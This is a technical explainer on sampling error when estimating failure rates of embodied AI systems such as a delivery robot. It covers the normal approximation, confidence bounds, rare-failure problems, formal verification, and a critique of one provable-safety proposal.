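# Why sampling error in AI safety tests has no guaranteed upper bound, and when a normal approximation is acceptable

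## How a failure rate is estimated from test scenarios

Testers usually assess an AI system's safety by running it through a sample of situations and reporting the share that end badly. They use this share to estimate the probability of failure across all the situations the system could meet, of which any test covers a small part. The difference between the reported share and that probability is the sampling error. The most familiar way to judge its likely size is to treat it as normally distributed, following a bell-shaped curve. This holds exactly only in the limit of an infinitely large sample, and it depends on how the testers gathered their sample.

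The problem is most serious for embodied systems, which are AI models that control a physical machine such as a robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Their failures can injure people, so the tolerable failure rates are low. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects. Suppose a delivery robot is designed to carry parcels along city pavements, and its maker runs it through 10,000 simulated trips before the first real one.

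### Scenarios and their outcomes

Each of those trips is a scenario, meaning a starting situation and everything that happens until the run ends. Engineers of self-driving cars use much the same definition. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) adopts a version in which a scenario begins with an initial scene and develops through further scenes over time. For the delivery robot, a scenario might begin at a kerb in the rain with a cyclist 20 metres away, and end when the robot reaches the far side or hits something.

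Testers do not have to write every scenario by hand. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) describes a common scheme in which a "logical" scenario lists the variables, such as the cyclist's speed or the grip of the wet ground, and gives each a range or a probability distribution. A "concrete" scenario fixes all the values, so it is one sample from the logical scenario. The test distribution is the set of probabilities with which scenarios occur in testing. It may differ from the distribution in real use, which is a separate problem from sampling error.

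Every scenario x then receives an outcome f(x), equal to 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 if it ended safely. The outcome can be hard to judge. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hovered over the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three authors present called the run a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends writing the criteria before the test, in enough detail to settle such cases. The formulas for sampling error use the 0s and 1s as inputs, so they cannot resolve this kind of disagreement.

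### The failure rate and the observed share

The failure rate p is the expected value of f(x) when x comes from the test distribution. An expected value is an average in which each possible value counts in proportion to its probability. Here the only values are 1 and 0, so the average reduces to a probability:

p = E[f(x)] = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(no failure) = P(failure)

*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the same form for the failure probability of a simulated system. *Math, Numerics, & Programming (for Mechanical Engineers)*, a set of MIT course notes (Yano, Penn and colleagues, 2012), says such a probability can be read as the chance that the next random set of conditions leads to failure, or as the frequency of failure over a whole population. For the delivery robot, these are the chance that the next trip goes wrong and the share of all trips that go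 wrong.

Testers can't run every possible scenario to compute the true failure rate p, so they draw n scenarios, count the k failures, and use the observed share k/n as their estimate. If the robot's 10,000 scenarios produce 0, 4 or 400 failures, the estimate is 0, 0.04% or 4%, respectively. The sampling error is k/n − p. If the true rate were 0.06% and the test produced 4 failures, the error would be −0.02 percentage points, but the maker would see only the 0.04% estimate.

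Whether a test result has sampling error depends on what the tester wants to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards institute, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second needs wider error margins because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Similarly, if a tester cared only about a robot's 10,000 simulated trips, and the robot behaved identically on every repeat, k/n would be the exact failure rate. But a safety claim concerns trips that the simulator has not run, so k/n is only an estimate.

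### Independent and identically distributed outcomes

Nearly all the standard formulas assume that outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like repeated tosses of one coin. The tosses are identically distributed because each has the same probability of heads. They are independent because, once that probability is known, the result of one toss doesn't help predict the next.

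Yano and colleagues illustrate the second condition with two examples. In the first, two fair coins are tossed. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, and learning that the first coin landed heads leaves the probability of heads on the second at 1/2. In the second example, a single fair coin is tossed and two numbers are recorded. One is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the other is 1 for tails and 0 for heads. Either number alone looks like the record of a fair coin, but each determines the other, so together they contain only one toss's worth of information.

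In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) apply the conditions to robots by requiring that no run influence the outcome of another and that the distribution not shift between runs. A test that continues while the sun sets breaks the second requirement because the lighting changes. Running the robot until there are enough good results also breaks the conditions, because the length of the test then depends on its outcomes. Vincent and colleagues advise testers to fix the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions in advance.

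A large shift can go unnoticed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy (the learned program that chooses the robot's movements), and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the lab was reorganised, they tested it again from the same starting arrangements and it failed all 8 times. If the failure rate had still been 35%, the probability of eight independent failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. Pooling all 28 runs would give a failure rate that is wrong for the lab both before and after the reorganisation.

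Outcomes can be identically distributed even when the scenarios differ. In the same shirt-folding tests, two policies always succeeded from three of the starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If a tester picks the arrangement at random before every run, each run has the same overall chance of failure, and the outcomes can be i.i.d. Likewise, the delivery robot can face both dry and icy pavements in the same test, as long as the simulator draws afresh from the same distribution each time.

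Robot researchers often reset the scene between runs to justify treating the runs as independent. In *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on giving robot policies a memory, an operator resets and randomises the scene before each real-world run, and the analysis counts every run as an independent trial. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, deliberately omits the resets. Each job starts from whatever state the earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as independent observations would understate the uncertainty. *HolidayFactory 1.0* concludes that the analysis should either treat the whole run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs within it.

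### The standard error

Under the i.i.d. assumption, it takes only a few lines to work out how much k/n varies from one test to another. Start with a single scenario. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value, which equals E[f²] − (E[f])². Since f is either 0 or 1, f² is the same as f, and so:

Var(f) = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The count k is the sum of n such outcomes. Its variance consists of n copies of p(1 − p), plus a cross term for each pair of different scenarios i and j, namely E[(f(xᵢ) − p)(f(xⱼ) − p)]. If the outcomes are independent, this expectation splits into a product of two expectations, each of them zero. The cross terms vanish, which leaves np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n²:

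Var(k/n) = p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this variance, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the standard error of the observed share. It measures the typical size of the sampling error.

The derivation uses independence only once, to eliminate the cross terms. The expected value of k/n is p even if the runs are dependent, as long as each has failure probability p. An estimate from dependent runs can therefore be right on average but vary much more than the formula predicts.

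Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many scenarios. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, gives the usual 95% margin for a policy that succeeds half the time as about 30 percentage points either way with 10 runs of a task, and about 10 points with 100 runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that scores of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ by chance alone. The standard error of each score is between 10 and 11 points, and the survey estimates that telling such policies apart reliably takes roughly 356 independent trials per policy.

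The formula contains p, which the tester does not know. The usual remedy is to put the observed share in its place, with these results for the delivery robot:

| Failures in 10,000 scenarios | Observed share | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.02 percentage points |
| 400 | 4% | 0.20 percentage points |

In a test of 10,000 runs, the standard error is about a twentieth of the estimated failure rate if the robot fails 400 times, and about half if it fails 4 times. With no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which cannot be right because 10,000 runs without a failure do not prove that the robot never fails.

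### The central limit theorem

A typical size is not yet a probability. To learn how often the sampling error exceeds, say, two standard errors, one needs the shape of its distribution, and here the central limit theorem comes in. Take the average of n i.i.d. quantities with a finite, non-zero variance. As n grows, the distribution of that average comes ever closer to a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual quantities. For a failure share, the theorem reads:

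√n (k/n − p) → N(0, p(1 − p)) as n → ∞

The right-hand side denotes a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance p(1 − p). Without the factor √n, the error would shrink towards zero and leave no shape to describe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the limit still holds when the tester replaces the unknown variance with its estimate from the sample. The tester can then use the known proportions of the normal curve, which has about 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the centre, 95% within two and 99.7% within three.

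The arrow in the formula denotes a limit, which does not determine how close the two distributions are at n = 10,000 or any other particular n. Sometimes they are close even when n is small. Yano and colleagues plot the distribution of the sum of three random numbers, each drawn evenly from an interval, and it already resembles the bell curve. But those numbers have a symmetric distribution, unlike the outcomes of a fairly safe robot. At a true failure rate of 0.04%, the robot's test yields 4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation places about 2% of its probability below zero failures.

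### Confidence level and coverage

If the robot's maker repeated the whole campaign a thousand times, with 10,000 fresh scenarios each time, the failure rate p would stay the same but the number of failures would vary, perhaps 4, then 7, then 2. After each campaign, the maker would use the same recipe to turn the count into a bound on p. The recipe's coverage is the share of campaigns in which the bound is correct, meaning that p does not lie beyond it. The confidence level is the coverage that the recipe's designer claims. If that claim is right, a 95% bound would be correct in about 950 of the thousand campaigns.

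Yano and colleagues simulated this experiment with 50 campaigns of 100 fair coin tosses, computing 80% and 95% confidence intervals for the probability of heads after each campaign. The 80% intervals contained the true value in 82% of the campaigns, and the 95% intervals contained it in 94%. Deviations of that size are not unusual with only 50 repetitions.

Terminology varies between papers. Vincent and colleagues define confidence as the probability that the bound holds, and note that it is also called coverage. Bowyer and colleagues call the claimed figure "nominal coverage" and compare it with the coverage they measure. This distinction is useful because a method with 95% nominal coverage can have lower actual coverage. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) requires an interval to have at least its nominal coverage at any finite number of evaluations.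 The central limit theorem alone cannot guarantee this, but some other methods do.

The 95% describes how often the method would produce a bound above p over repeated campaigns. It is not the probability that p lies below the bound from one completed campaign, since both are then fixed numbers. Assigning a probability to p itself requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what the analyst believed about p before the test. *Memory Without Curation* uses a Bayesian analysis whose prior treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Such a prior may suit a comparison of laboratory policies, but for a machine with very few failures, the choice of prior can change the result considerably.

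### Why a safety claim needs an upper bound

He and colleagues express the aim of a safety argument as showing that the failure rate is below a threshold. Only one kind of mistake threatens such a claim. If the robot is safer than its maker believes, the maker may waste money on further work, but pedestrians come to no harm. What the claim needs is a one-sided upper bound U, a number computed from the test results such that

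P(p ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ

where 1 − δ is the confidence level and the probability refers to repeated campaigns.

A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. A one-sided bound can assign the full 5% to the more dangerous error, underestimating the failure rate, which makes the bound tighter. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that succeeds in all 20 trials. The two-sided 95% interval for its success rate extends down to 83.2%, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%. The corresponding one-sided bound on the failure rate is 13.9%.

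*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned control policies, passes a policy only if the bound U is no higher than the largest acceptable failure probability. The confidence level limits how often an unlucky sample may mislead the tester, while the acceptable failure probability reflects how much risk society or the operator will accept. These are separate choices, so raising the confidence level does not lower the acceptable failure probability. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) applies the same rule to many candidate policies at once. It requires a higher confidence level for each test, because every additional candidate is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass.

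Vincent and colleagues point out that bounds of this type are useful for showing that a policy meets a threshold, not for showing that it doesn't. A policy whose bound exceeds the threshold is not necessarily unsafe, because a short test produces a high bound even for an excellent robot.

Suppose the city will admit the delivery robot only if it fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. If the robot fails in 400 of 10,000 scenarios, the observed share of failures is forty times the limit, and the maker has no case for admission. If it fails in 4 or none, the share is comfortably below the limit, and the decision depends on how far the upper bound lies above the share.

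## Where sampling error enters a safety argument for an embodied system

The city wants a limit on the delivery robot's failure rate on real pavements, but the test measures the share of failures on simulated ones. He et al. propose a way to connect the two, called "provable probabilistic safety". Ideally, one would prove that a machine is safe in every possible scenario, but they consider this impractical for complex systems because of rare and complicated situations. Ordinary testing is practical but gives no guarantee. They therefore propose to prove that the average failure rate is below a threshold θ, and to lower θ step by step as the system improves. For the city, θ is 1 in 1,000.

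*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) arrives at the same target from software testing, calling it the "probability of failure per scenario". It argues that safety claims for self-driving cars need a firmer statistical basis. He and colleagues explicitly list three errors that separate a test result from the real failure rate, including sampling error.

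### From the observed share to the real failure rate

In the current version of the proposal, the distribution of scenarios depends on how the system behaves and on how its environment behaves. A simulator models both imperfectly, so there are three failure rates to keep apart:

- p_real is the rate for the real robot on real streets.
- p_mix is the rate for the real robot on the simulator's version of the streets.
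- p is the rate for the simulated robot on the simulated streets, which is the rate that the test samples.

Nobody has to measure p_mix. It serves only to separate the two modelling errors. The derivation adds and subtracts terms until the observed share k/n appears. Subtracting p_mix from p_real and adding it back gives

p_real = p_mix + (p_real − p_mix)

Doing the same with p, and then with k/n, gives

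p_real = k/n + (p − k/n) + (p_mix − p) + (p_real − p_mix)

Every added term cancels, so this is an identity. A number never exceeds its absolute value, and therefore

p_real ≤ k/n + |p − k/n| + |p_mix − p| + |p_real − p_mix|

The three absolute values are the sizes of the sampling error, the error from the model of the system and the error from the model of the environment. If the right-hand side is below θ, so is the real failure rate.

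Suppose the robot's test produces 4 failures in 10,000, or 0.04%, while p is 0.05%, p_mix is 0.07% and p_real is 0.09%. The right-hand side is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09%, which here equals the real rate. If the real streets are instead gentler than the simulated ones and p_real is only 0.05%, the last difference is −0.02 percentage points, but its absolute value is still 0.02, so the right-hand side stays at 0.09%. Taking absolute values keeps the limit valid but prevents errors of opposite sign from cancelling.

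Only the sampling error shrinks as the maker runs more scenarios. At p = 0.05%, its typical size falls from 0.022 percentage points with 10,000 scenarios to 0.002 with a million, while the two modelling errors still add up to 0.04 points. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) recommends that uncertainty estimates separate the variability within a simulation from doubt about how well the simulation matches reality. A margin of error computed from simulated runs alone, however narrow, covers only the variability.

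The first version of the proposal, posted in June 2025, defines the error in the system model as the average discrepancy between the simulator's verdicts and the real outcomes over the tested scenarios. For example, if the simulator gives the robot too much grip on ice, it may record a safe stop where the real robot would have hit someone. The current version instead compares two failure rates, because a robot that behaves differently also brings about different scenarios.

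The main condition in the first version also keeps the signs of the errors. It requires the observed share plus the three signed errors to be below θ. By the identity above, this sum is exactly the real failure rate, so the condition only restates the goal. It becomes useful once the tester can replace each unknown error with a limit on its size.

### The normal formula for the sampling error

He and colleagues derive that limit for the sampling error from the central limit theorem, in section S2 of the first version's supplement. They assume that the system's behaviour is independent and identically distributed across the sampled scenarios. Let σ = √(p(1 − p)) be the standard deviation of a single outcome. Under that assumption, the error divided by its standard error σ/√n approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the sample is large.

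An error larger than a is an error of more than a√n/σ standard errors. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The probability of exceeding z is 1 − Φ(z), and by symmetry the probability of falling below −z is the same. Adding the two tails gives

P(|k/n − p| > a) = 2[1 − Φ(a√n/σ)]

The supplement has an equals sign here, although for any finite n the two sides are only approximately equal.

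If a robot with a true failure rate of 0.04% is tested on 10,000 scenarios, the normal approximation gives a probability of about 4.5% that the observed failure rate is off by more than 0.04 percentage points. With p = 0.0004, σ is about 0.02. With a = 0.0004 and √n = 100, the error has to exceed a√n/σ = 0.04/0.02 = 2 standard errors, which has probability 2[1 − Φ(2)].

Only half of that 4.5% threatens a safety claim, because only half covers results where the observed share is more than 0.04 points below the true rate. An underestimate that large would require fewer than zero failures here, so the formula assigns a 2.3% probability to a dangerous error that cannot occur in this test.

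He and colleagues do not present the result as a strict limit, writing in the first version that a larger n helps to measure and control the sampling error "despite the lack of a guaranteed upper bound". A guaranteed bound could hold for every sample or with at least a stated probability, and the normal formula provides neither kind. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on verifying dynamical systems, similarly acknowledges that estimates from random simulation allow only probabilistic statements.

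The first version therefore relaxes its condition. The observed share plus the three errors no longer has to be below θ without exception, but only with probability greater than 1 − α, where α is a small error probability like the δ in the definition of an upper bound. Taken literally, this doesn't work with signed errors. Their sum with the observed share is the real failure rate, a fixed number, so the probability of its being below θ is either 0 or 1. The randomness has to be in a limit that the tester computes from the sample. A workable version is

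P(p_real ≤ k/n + a + b + c) ≥ 1 − α

where a is the allowance for sampling error, and b and c are limits on the two modelling errors. The maker then checks whether k/n + a + b + c is below θ. If b and c are also estimates that may be wrong, α has to cover all three chances of error. A maker who wants 95% confidence overall could, for example, allow 3% for the sampling error and 1% for each of the others.

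The supplement to the current version derives the condition with absolute errors and attaches no probability to it. It describes the aim of the verification phase as proving "the upper bound of the residual risk", meaning the failure rate that remains after the designers' other precautions. The inequality behind the condition is true for every sample, but one of its terms is the sampling error, |p − k/n|, which nobody can calculate without knowing p. To use the inequality, a tester must replace that term with a computed allowance, which can be too small.

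### Estimating the variance from the same sample

The normal formula needs σ, which the tester again estimates by substituting the observed share for p, as *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) also suggests. For a robot with few failures, the result depends heavily on luck. For the same robot, with a true failure rate of 0.04%, the table shows what its maker would calculate after tests with different numbers of failures.

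| Failures in 10,000 scenarios | How often this count occurs | Estimated σ | Calculated probability of an error above 0.04 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0 | 0 (as a limit) |
| 1 | 7.3% | 0.010 | 0.006% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 0.020 | 4.5% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 0.028 | 16% |

The correct input for σ is 0.020 in every row. A maker who sees one failure would calculate a chance of about 1 in 16,000 that the test is off by more than 0.04 points. That test has already underestimated the failure rate by 0.03 points, making the system look safer than it is. A sample with too few failures lowers both the estimated failure rate and the estimated σ, so the more the test underestimates the failure rate, the narrower the margin of error becomes.

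The maker could avoid estimating σ by assuming its largest possible value, which is 1/2 because the variance p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. This assumption is safe, but it makes the margin too wide to be useful for a robot that fails this rarely. With σ = 1/2 and 10,000 scenarios, the normal formula gives a 95% margin of 0.98 percentage points, almost ten times the city's limit.

### Rare failures and relative error

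The variance of outcomes scored 0 or 1 is small when failures are rare, though the supplement describes it as large. If p is the probability of failure, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small and approaches zero as p does. A robot that rarely fails produces almost all zeros, so its outcomes vary little.

What grows is the error in proportion to p. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, a paper on decisions under extreme risks, define the relative error of a single run as its standard deviation divided by its mean:

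σ/p = √(p(1 − p))/p = √((1 − p)/p)

With n scenarios, the estimated failure probability has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)), where p is the true failure probability. Reducing this error to 10% takes n = 100(1 − p)/p scenarios, or about 100/p when failures are rare. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives the same rule in powers of ten, requiring about 10^(r+2) simulations for a failure probability of 10^(−r).

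| True failure rate | Standard error with 10,000 scenarios | Standard error relative to the rate | Scenarios needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 percentage points | 4.9% | 2,400 |
| 0.04% | 0.02 points | 50% | 250,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 points | 10 times the rate | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003 points | 316 times the rate | 100 billion |

From the top row to the bottom, the absolute error becomes thousands of times smaller, while the relative error grows from a twentieth of the failure rate to hundreds of times the failure rate. At a failure rate of one in a million, 99% of tests with 10,000 scenarios would contain no failures. Lam and Meesena point out that the estimate would then most likely be zero, with no indication of how small the true rate is.

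A relative error of 10% is still only a typical size. If the maker wants the estimate to be within 10% of the true rate in 95% of campaigns, the normal approximation requires about 384/p scenarios, or 960,000 for the robot with a rate of 0.04%. Lam and Meesena use Chebyshev's inequality instead, which limits how often any random quantity with a known variance can stray from its mean, whatever the shape of its distribution:

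P(|k/n − p| > εp) ≤ (1 − p)/(ε²pn)

Here ε is the permitted relative error. With ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, Chebyshev's inequality requires about 2,000/p scenarios, or 5 million for the same robot. This is about five times as many as the normal formula requires, because Chebyshev's limit must hold at every sample size. The inequality also depends on p, so it is more useful for planning a test than for interpreting its result.

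A maker who only has to show that the failure rate is below a threshold may not need this precision. The precision needed depends on the gap between the true failure rate p and the threshold θ. If the true rate is 0.04%, it is 0.06 percentage points below the city's limit of 0.1%, which is three standard errors with 10,000 scenarios. If the true rate is 0.09%, the gap is only 0.01 percentage points, and reducing the standard error to that size takes 90,000 scenarios.

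The maker also has to repeat this testing. He and colleagues note that a single software update can change an AI system's behaviour significantly, so they would verify the system again after each one. To keep up with updates, they suggest importance sampling, which tests dangerous scenarios more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

### Proving part of the scenarios safe

He and colleagues also propose reducing the number of scenarios that need sampling. They split the scenarios into a region Ω, where engineers prove that the system never fails, and the rest, which testers sample. The proof would use formal methods, which verify mathematically that a system meets a specification such as "keep a safe distance from other vehicles". He and colleagues suggest that Ω cover most normal situations and leave out the extreme cases that would make a proof too hard. Such a proof relies on explicit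 assumptions, for instance that other road users obey the traffic rules.

Let w be the probability that a scenario lies outside Ω. (He and colleagues write this share as 1/α, with an α unrelated to the error probability above.) All failures now happen in the unverified region, so the failure rate within it is p/w. The tester draws n scenarios from that region, finds the share that fail and multiplies it by w. Multiplying an estimate by w multiplies its variance by w², so the variance is

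w² × (p/w)(1 − p/w)/n = p(w − p)/n

Without the split, the variance of the estimated failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. The split multiplies this by (w − p)/(1 − p), which is close to w when failures are much rarer than unverified scenarios.

Suppose the maker proves the robot safe in 90% of trips, weighted by probability, such as those on dry, empty pavements. Then the unverified share w is 0.1, and a robot with an overall failure rate of 0.04% fails in 0.4% of the unverified trips. Testing 10,000 unverified trips produces 40 failures on average, compared with 4 in 10,000 trips drawn from the full distribution. The standard error of the overall rate drops from 0.020 to 0.0063 percentage points, about the same as if the maker had tested ten times as many trips from the full distribution.

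The proof also limits the failure rate without relying on sampling. If the robot cannot fail in 90% of trips, its failure rate is at most 10% whatever the test shows, provided that the proof's assumptions and the 90% figure are right. But this limit is a hundred times too high for the city's purposes.

In the current version, He and colleagues state that the split makes the sampling error itself strictly smaller, not only its variance. This can't be true for every pair of samples. A test of 10,000 scenarios from the full distribution has a 19.5% chance of producing exactly 4 failures. Its sampling error is then zero, and no other error can be strictly smaller. If the test of the unverified region produced 43 failures, its estimate would be 0.043%, which is further from the true rate of 0.04%.

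The proof reasonably treats 10,000 scenarios from the unverified tenth as equivalent to 100,000 from the full distribution, since the other 90,000 are known to be safe and need not be run. But it then assumes that 100,000 scenarios must give a smaller error than 10,000, which is true on average but not in every case. For example, two tosses of a fair coin may give exactly one head while the next four give three. If the robot's maker ran both kinds of test independently, testing only the unverified tenth would give the smaller error about three times out of four.

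In the first version's supplement, He and colleagues state the benefit more carefully. They argue that the split lowers the variance, and therefore the probability that the sampling error exceeds any given a. This is correct to the extent that the normal approximation is, and it is enough for a safety argument.

The split also requires the maker to know w. If the maker assumes that unverified scenarios account for 10% of real trips when they account for 20%, the estimate of the overall failure rate will be half what it should be, and more sampling inside the unverified region won't reveal the mistake. For ordinary software, w can sometimes be calculated exactly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a small safety monitor. Its input is a whole number, with small numbers much more common than large ones, and it can fail only when the input is 50 or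 more. An automated prover establishes in one step that all smaller inputs are safe. The formula for the input distribution gives these smaller inputs a total probability of 99.43%. Only about one random input in 176 falls in the remaining region, so each test inside it is worth about 176 tests drawn from the full distribution.

Ray and Thakkar also replace the normal approximation with a limit that holds at its stated confidence. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most the sum of the sampled regions' statistical margins, the full probability of any region neither proved safe nor sampled, and any error in the regions' estimated probabilities. Regions proved safe add nothing. The limit remains valid even if the program uses its results so far to decide when to stop. They point out that an interval from a normal approximation would not remain valid under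 such a stopping rule.

In the experiments, the combined method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling when failures were rare and concentrated in a few regions. When more than about 1% of inputs failed, plain sampling was more efficient. On 126 programs from a verification contest, the combined method found the exact failure rate for 59, which sampling alone cannot do, but its median margin was wider than with plain sampling, at 0.30 against 0.05 percentage points. The implementation assumes that the program is deterministic and that its inputs are whole numbers from a finite range, which vary independently with known probabilities. The delivery robot's maker does not know the probability that a cyclist appears in the rain, so w would itself be an estimate.

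## Why no sample can rule out a large error

Engineers use the word "bound" for limits of very different strength. The limit that Ray and Thakkar prove is wrong with a probability of at most δ. The margin from the normal formula is wrong with a probability of roughly δ, and sometimes very roughly. Other limits are never wrong. These need separate names:

- A certain bound holds for every sample that could occur.
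- A guaranteed-coverage bound may fail for an unlucky sample, but no more often than its confidence level allows, at every sample size and for every distribution in a stated class.
- An approximate bound has a coverage that approaches the confidence level as the sample grows. The normal approximation produces bounds of this kind.

*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guaranteed from approximate coverage. A guaranteed interval must contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ at the sample size the tester has, while an approximate interval only has to reach that probability in the limit as n → ∞.

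For any one failure rate p, the normal bound's coverage is close to its nominal level once n is large enough, but the necessary n depends on p, which the tester doesn't know. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, explain the problem with a sample made up entirely of zeros. If the delivery robot fails once in a million trips, 99% of tests with 10,000 scenarios contain no failures and so give a normal upper bound of zero, which is below the true rate. A bound with a nominal confidence of 95% is therefore right in only about 1% of tests. Testing 100 million scenarios largely fixes this for that robot, because the test then produces about 100 failures on average. But for a robot that fails once in 10 billion trips, the coverage is again about 1%. For any fixed n, the coverage approaches zero as the failure rate approaches zero.

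### Clean records from unsafe robots

A certain bound would spare the maker all of this, but sampling cannot supply a useful one. If each scenario fails independently with probability p, the probability that n scenarios all end safely is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

This is above zero for every p below 1. A clean test is therefore possible even for a terrible robot, although it may be extremely improbable:

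| True failure rate | Probability of no failures in 10,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 100 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 2 | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰¹¹ |

The same holds for records that contain failures. A particular sequence with k failures has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is also positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. If a method gives an upper bound U below 1 for one of these records, the bound can be wrong, because the same record can occur when the true failure rate is between U and 1. A method that is never wrong must therefore return U = 1 for every record, and the maker already knew before testing that the failure rate could not exceed 1.

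Testing more scenarios lowers the probabilities in the table, but never to zero. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, they are already so small that nobody would plan for a clean record. But that is a judgement about probabilities, and it should be expressed as a guaranteed-coverage bound.

### Finite lists, proofs and smoothness

The argument assumes that the outcomes of tested scenarios do not logically restrict the outcomes of untested ones. A tester who knows of such a restriction can sometimes get a guaranteed bound on the error.

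The simplest case is a finite list of scenarios. Suppose the robot will only travel 10,000 fixed routes, all equally often, and behaves identically each time it travels a given route. The maker tests 9,000 of them and finds no failures. At worst, all 1,000 remaining routes fail, so the failure rate cannot exceed 10%. In general, the failure rate cannot exceed the total probability of the routes that failed and the routes not yet tested. This limit holds even if the maker did not choose the test routes at random.

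To be certain that the failure rate is below the city's limit of 1 in 1,000, the maker would have to test more than 9,990 of the 10,000 routes. If the maker picked the 9,000 routes at random and accepts a small chance of error, it can state with 95% confidence that at most one route fails, a rate of 0.01%. If two routes failed, the sample would miss both with a probability of only about 1%.

The list of real scenarios is rarely this short. He and colleagues point to the "curse of dimensionality", meaning that the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment. Ten variables with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Covering 99.9% of them at one second per run would take a single computer about 317 years.

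Formal verification can establish whether a system is safe in untested scenarios, which is why He and colleagues' safe region needs no sampling. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes several forms of verification for neural networks. One translates the network and the desired property into a set of constraints, then uses a solver to determine whether any input in a given range violates the property. Other methods need less computation because they only calculate a conservative limit on the network's outputs. Bensalem and colleagues estimate that these methods can handle about 10,000 hidden neurons (internal computing units), while networks in real use had millions. They also consider a deterministic guarantee for a whole system infeasible in practice, because its environment is uncertain.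 For example, a proof that small changes in a camera image never alter the robot's steering does not establish what a cyclist will do.

Known smoothness works in a similar way. Let the clearance be the smallest distance between the robot and a cyclist during a run. Suppose engineers can prove that changing the cyclist's speed by 1 metre per second changes the clearance by at most 0.5 metres. (Such a limit on the rate of change is called a Lipschitz constant.) They test the robot at intervals of 0.2 metres per second, and the clearance is always at least 0.1 metres. Every speed in between is within 0.1 metres per second of a tested one, so its clearance is at least 0.05 metres and the robot never hits the cyclist. The number of tests again grows exponentially with the number of other conditions that can vary, such as the weather, the slope and the cyclist's direction.

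There is even a certain bound on the error of an average, the Koksma-Hlawka inequality:

|estimate − true mean| ≤ (unevenness of the test points) × (total variation of f)

The total variation measures how much f rises and falls over the whole space of scenarios. Jain and colleagues observe that if both factors were known, the inequality would describe the uncertainty perfectly, without any probabilities. But calculating the unevenness takes a great deal of computation, and the variation is ordinarily far harder to find than the mean. The inequality is particularly unsuited to safety tests because an outcome scored 0 or 1 jumps at the boundary between safe and unsafe scenarios, and with two or more variables such a jump usually makes the total variation infinite.

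### Losses without an upper limit

For a failure rate, the tester can still rely on guaranteed coverage. The tester can't do so if the city asks about the average harm per trip and nobody can put a limit on how much harm one trip might do. He and colleagues score scenarios 0 or 1 but note that their discussion also applies to more general measures of safety. The separation into sampling and modelling errors does apply to those measures, but the sampling error has a guaranteed limit only if the measure has a limited range or meets some comparable condition.

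*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proves a theorem about any class of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution, and every mixture of two distributions is also in the class. Suppose a method produces a set of values that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever distribution in the class is the true one. Then the set also contains any other given number with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the average damage could be a million euros or a trillion, a 95% interval with this guarantee would have at least a 95% chance of including each of these values.

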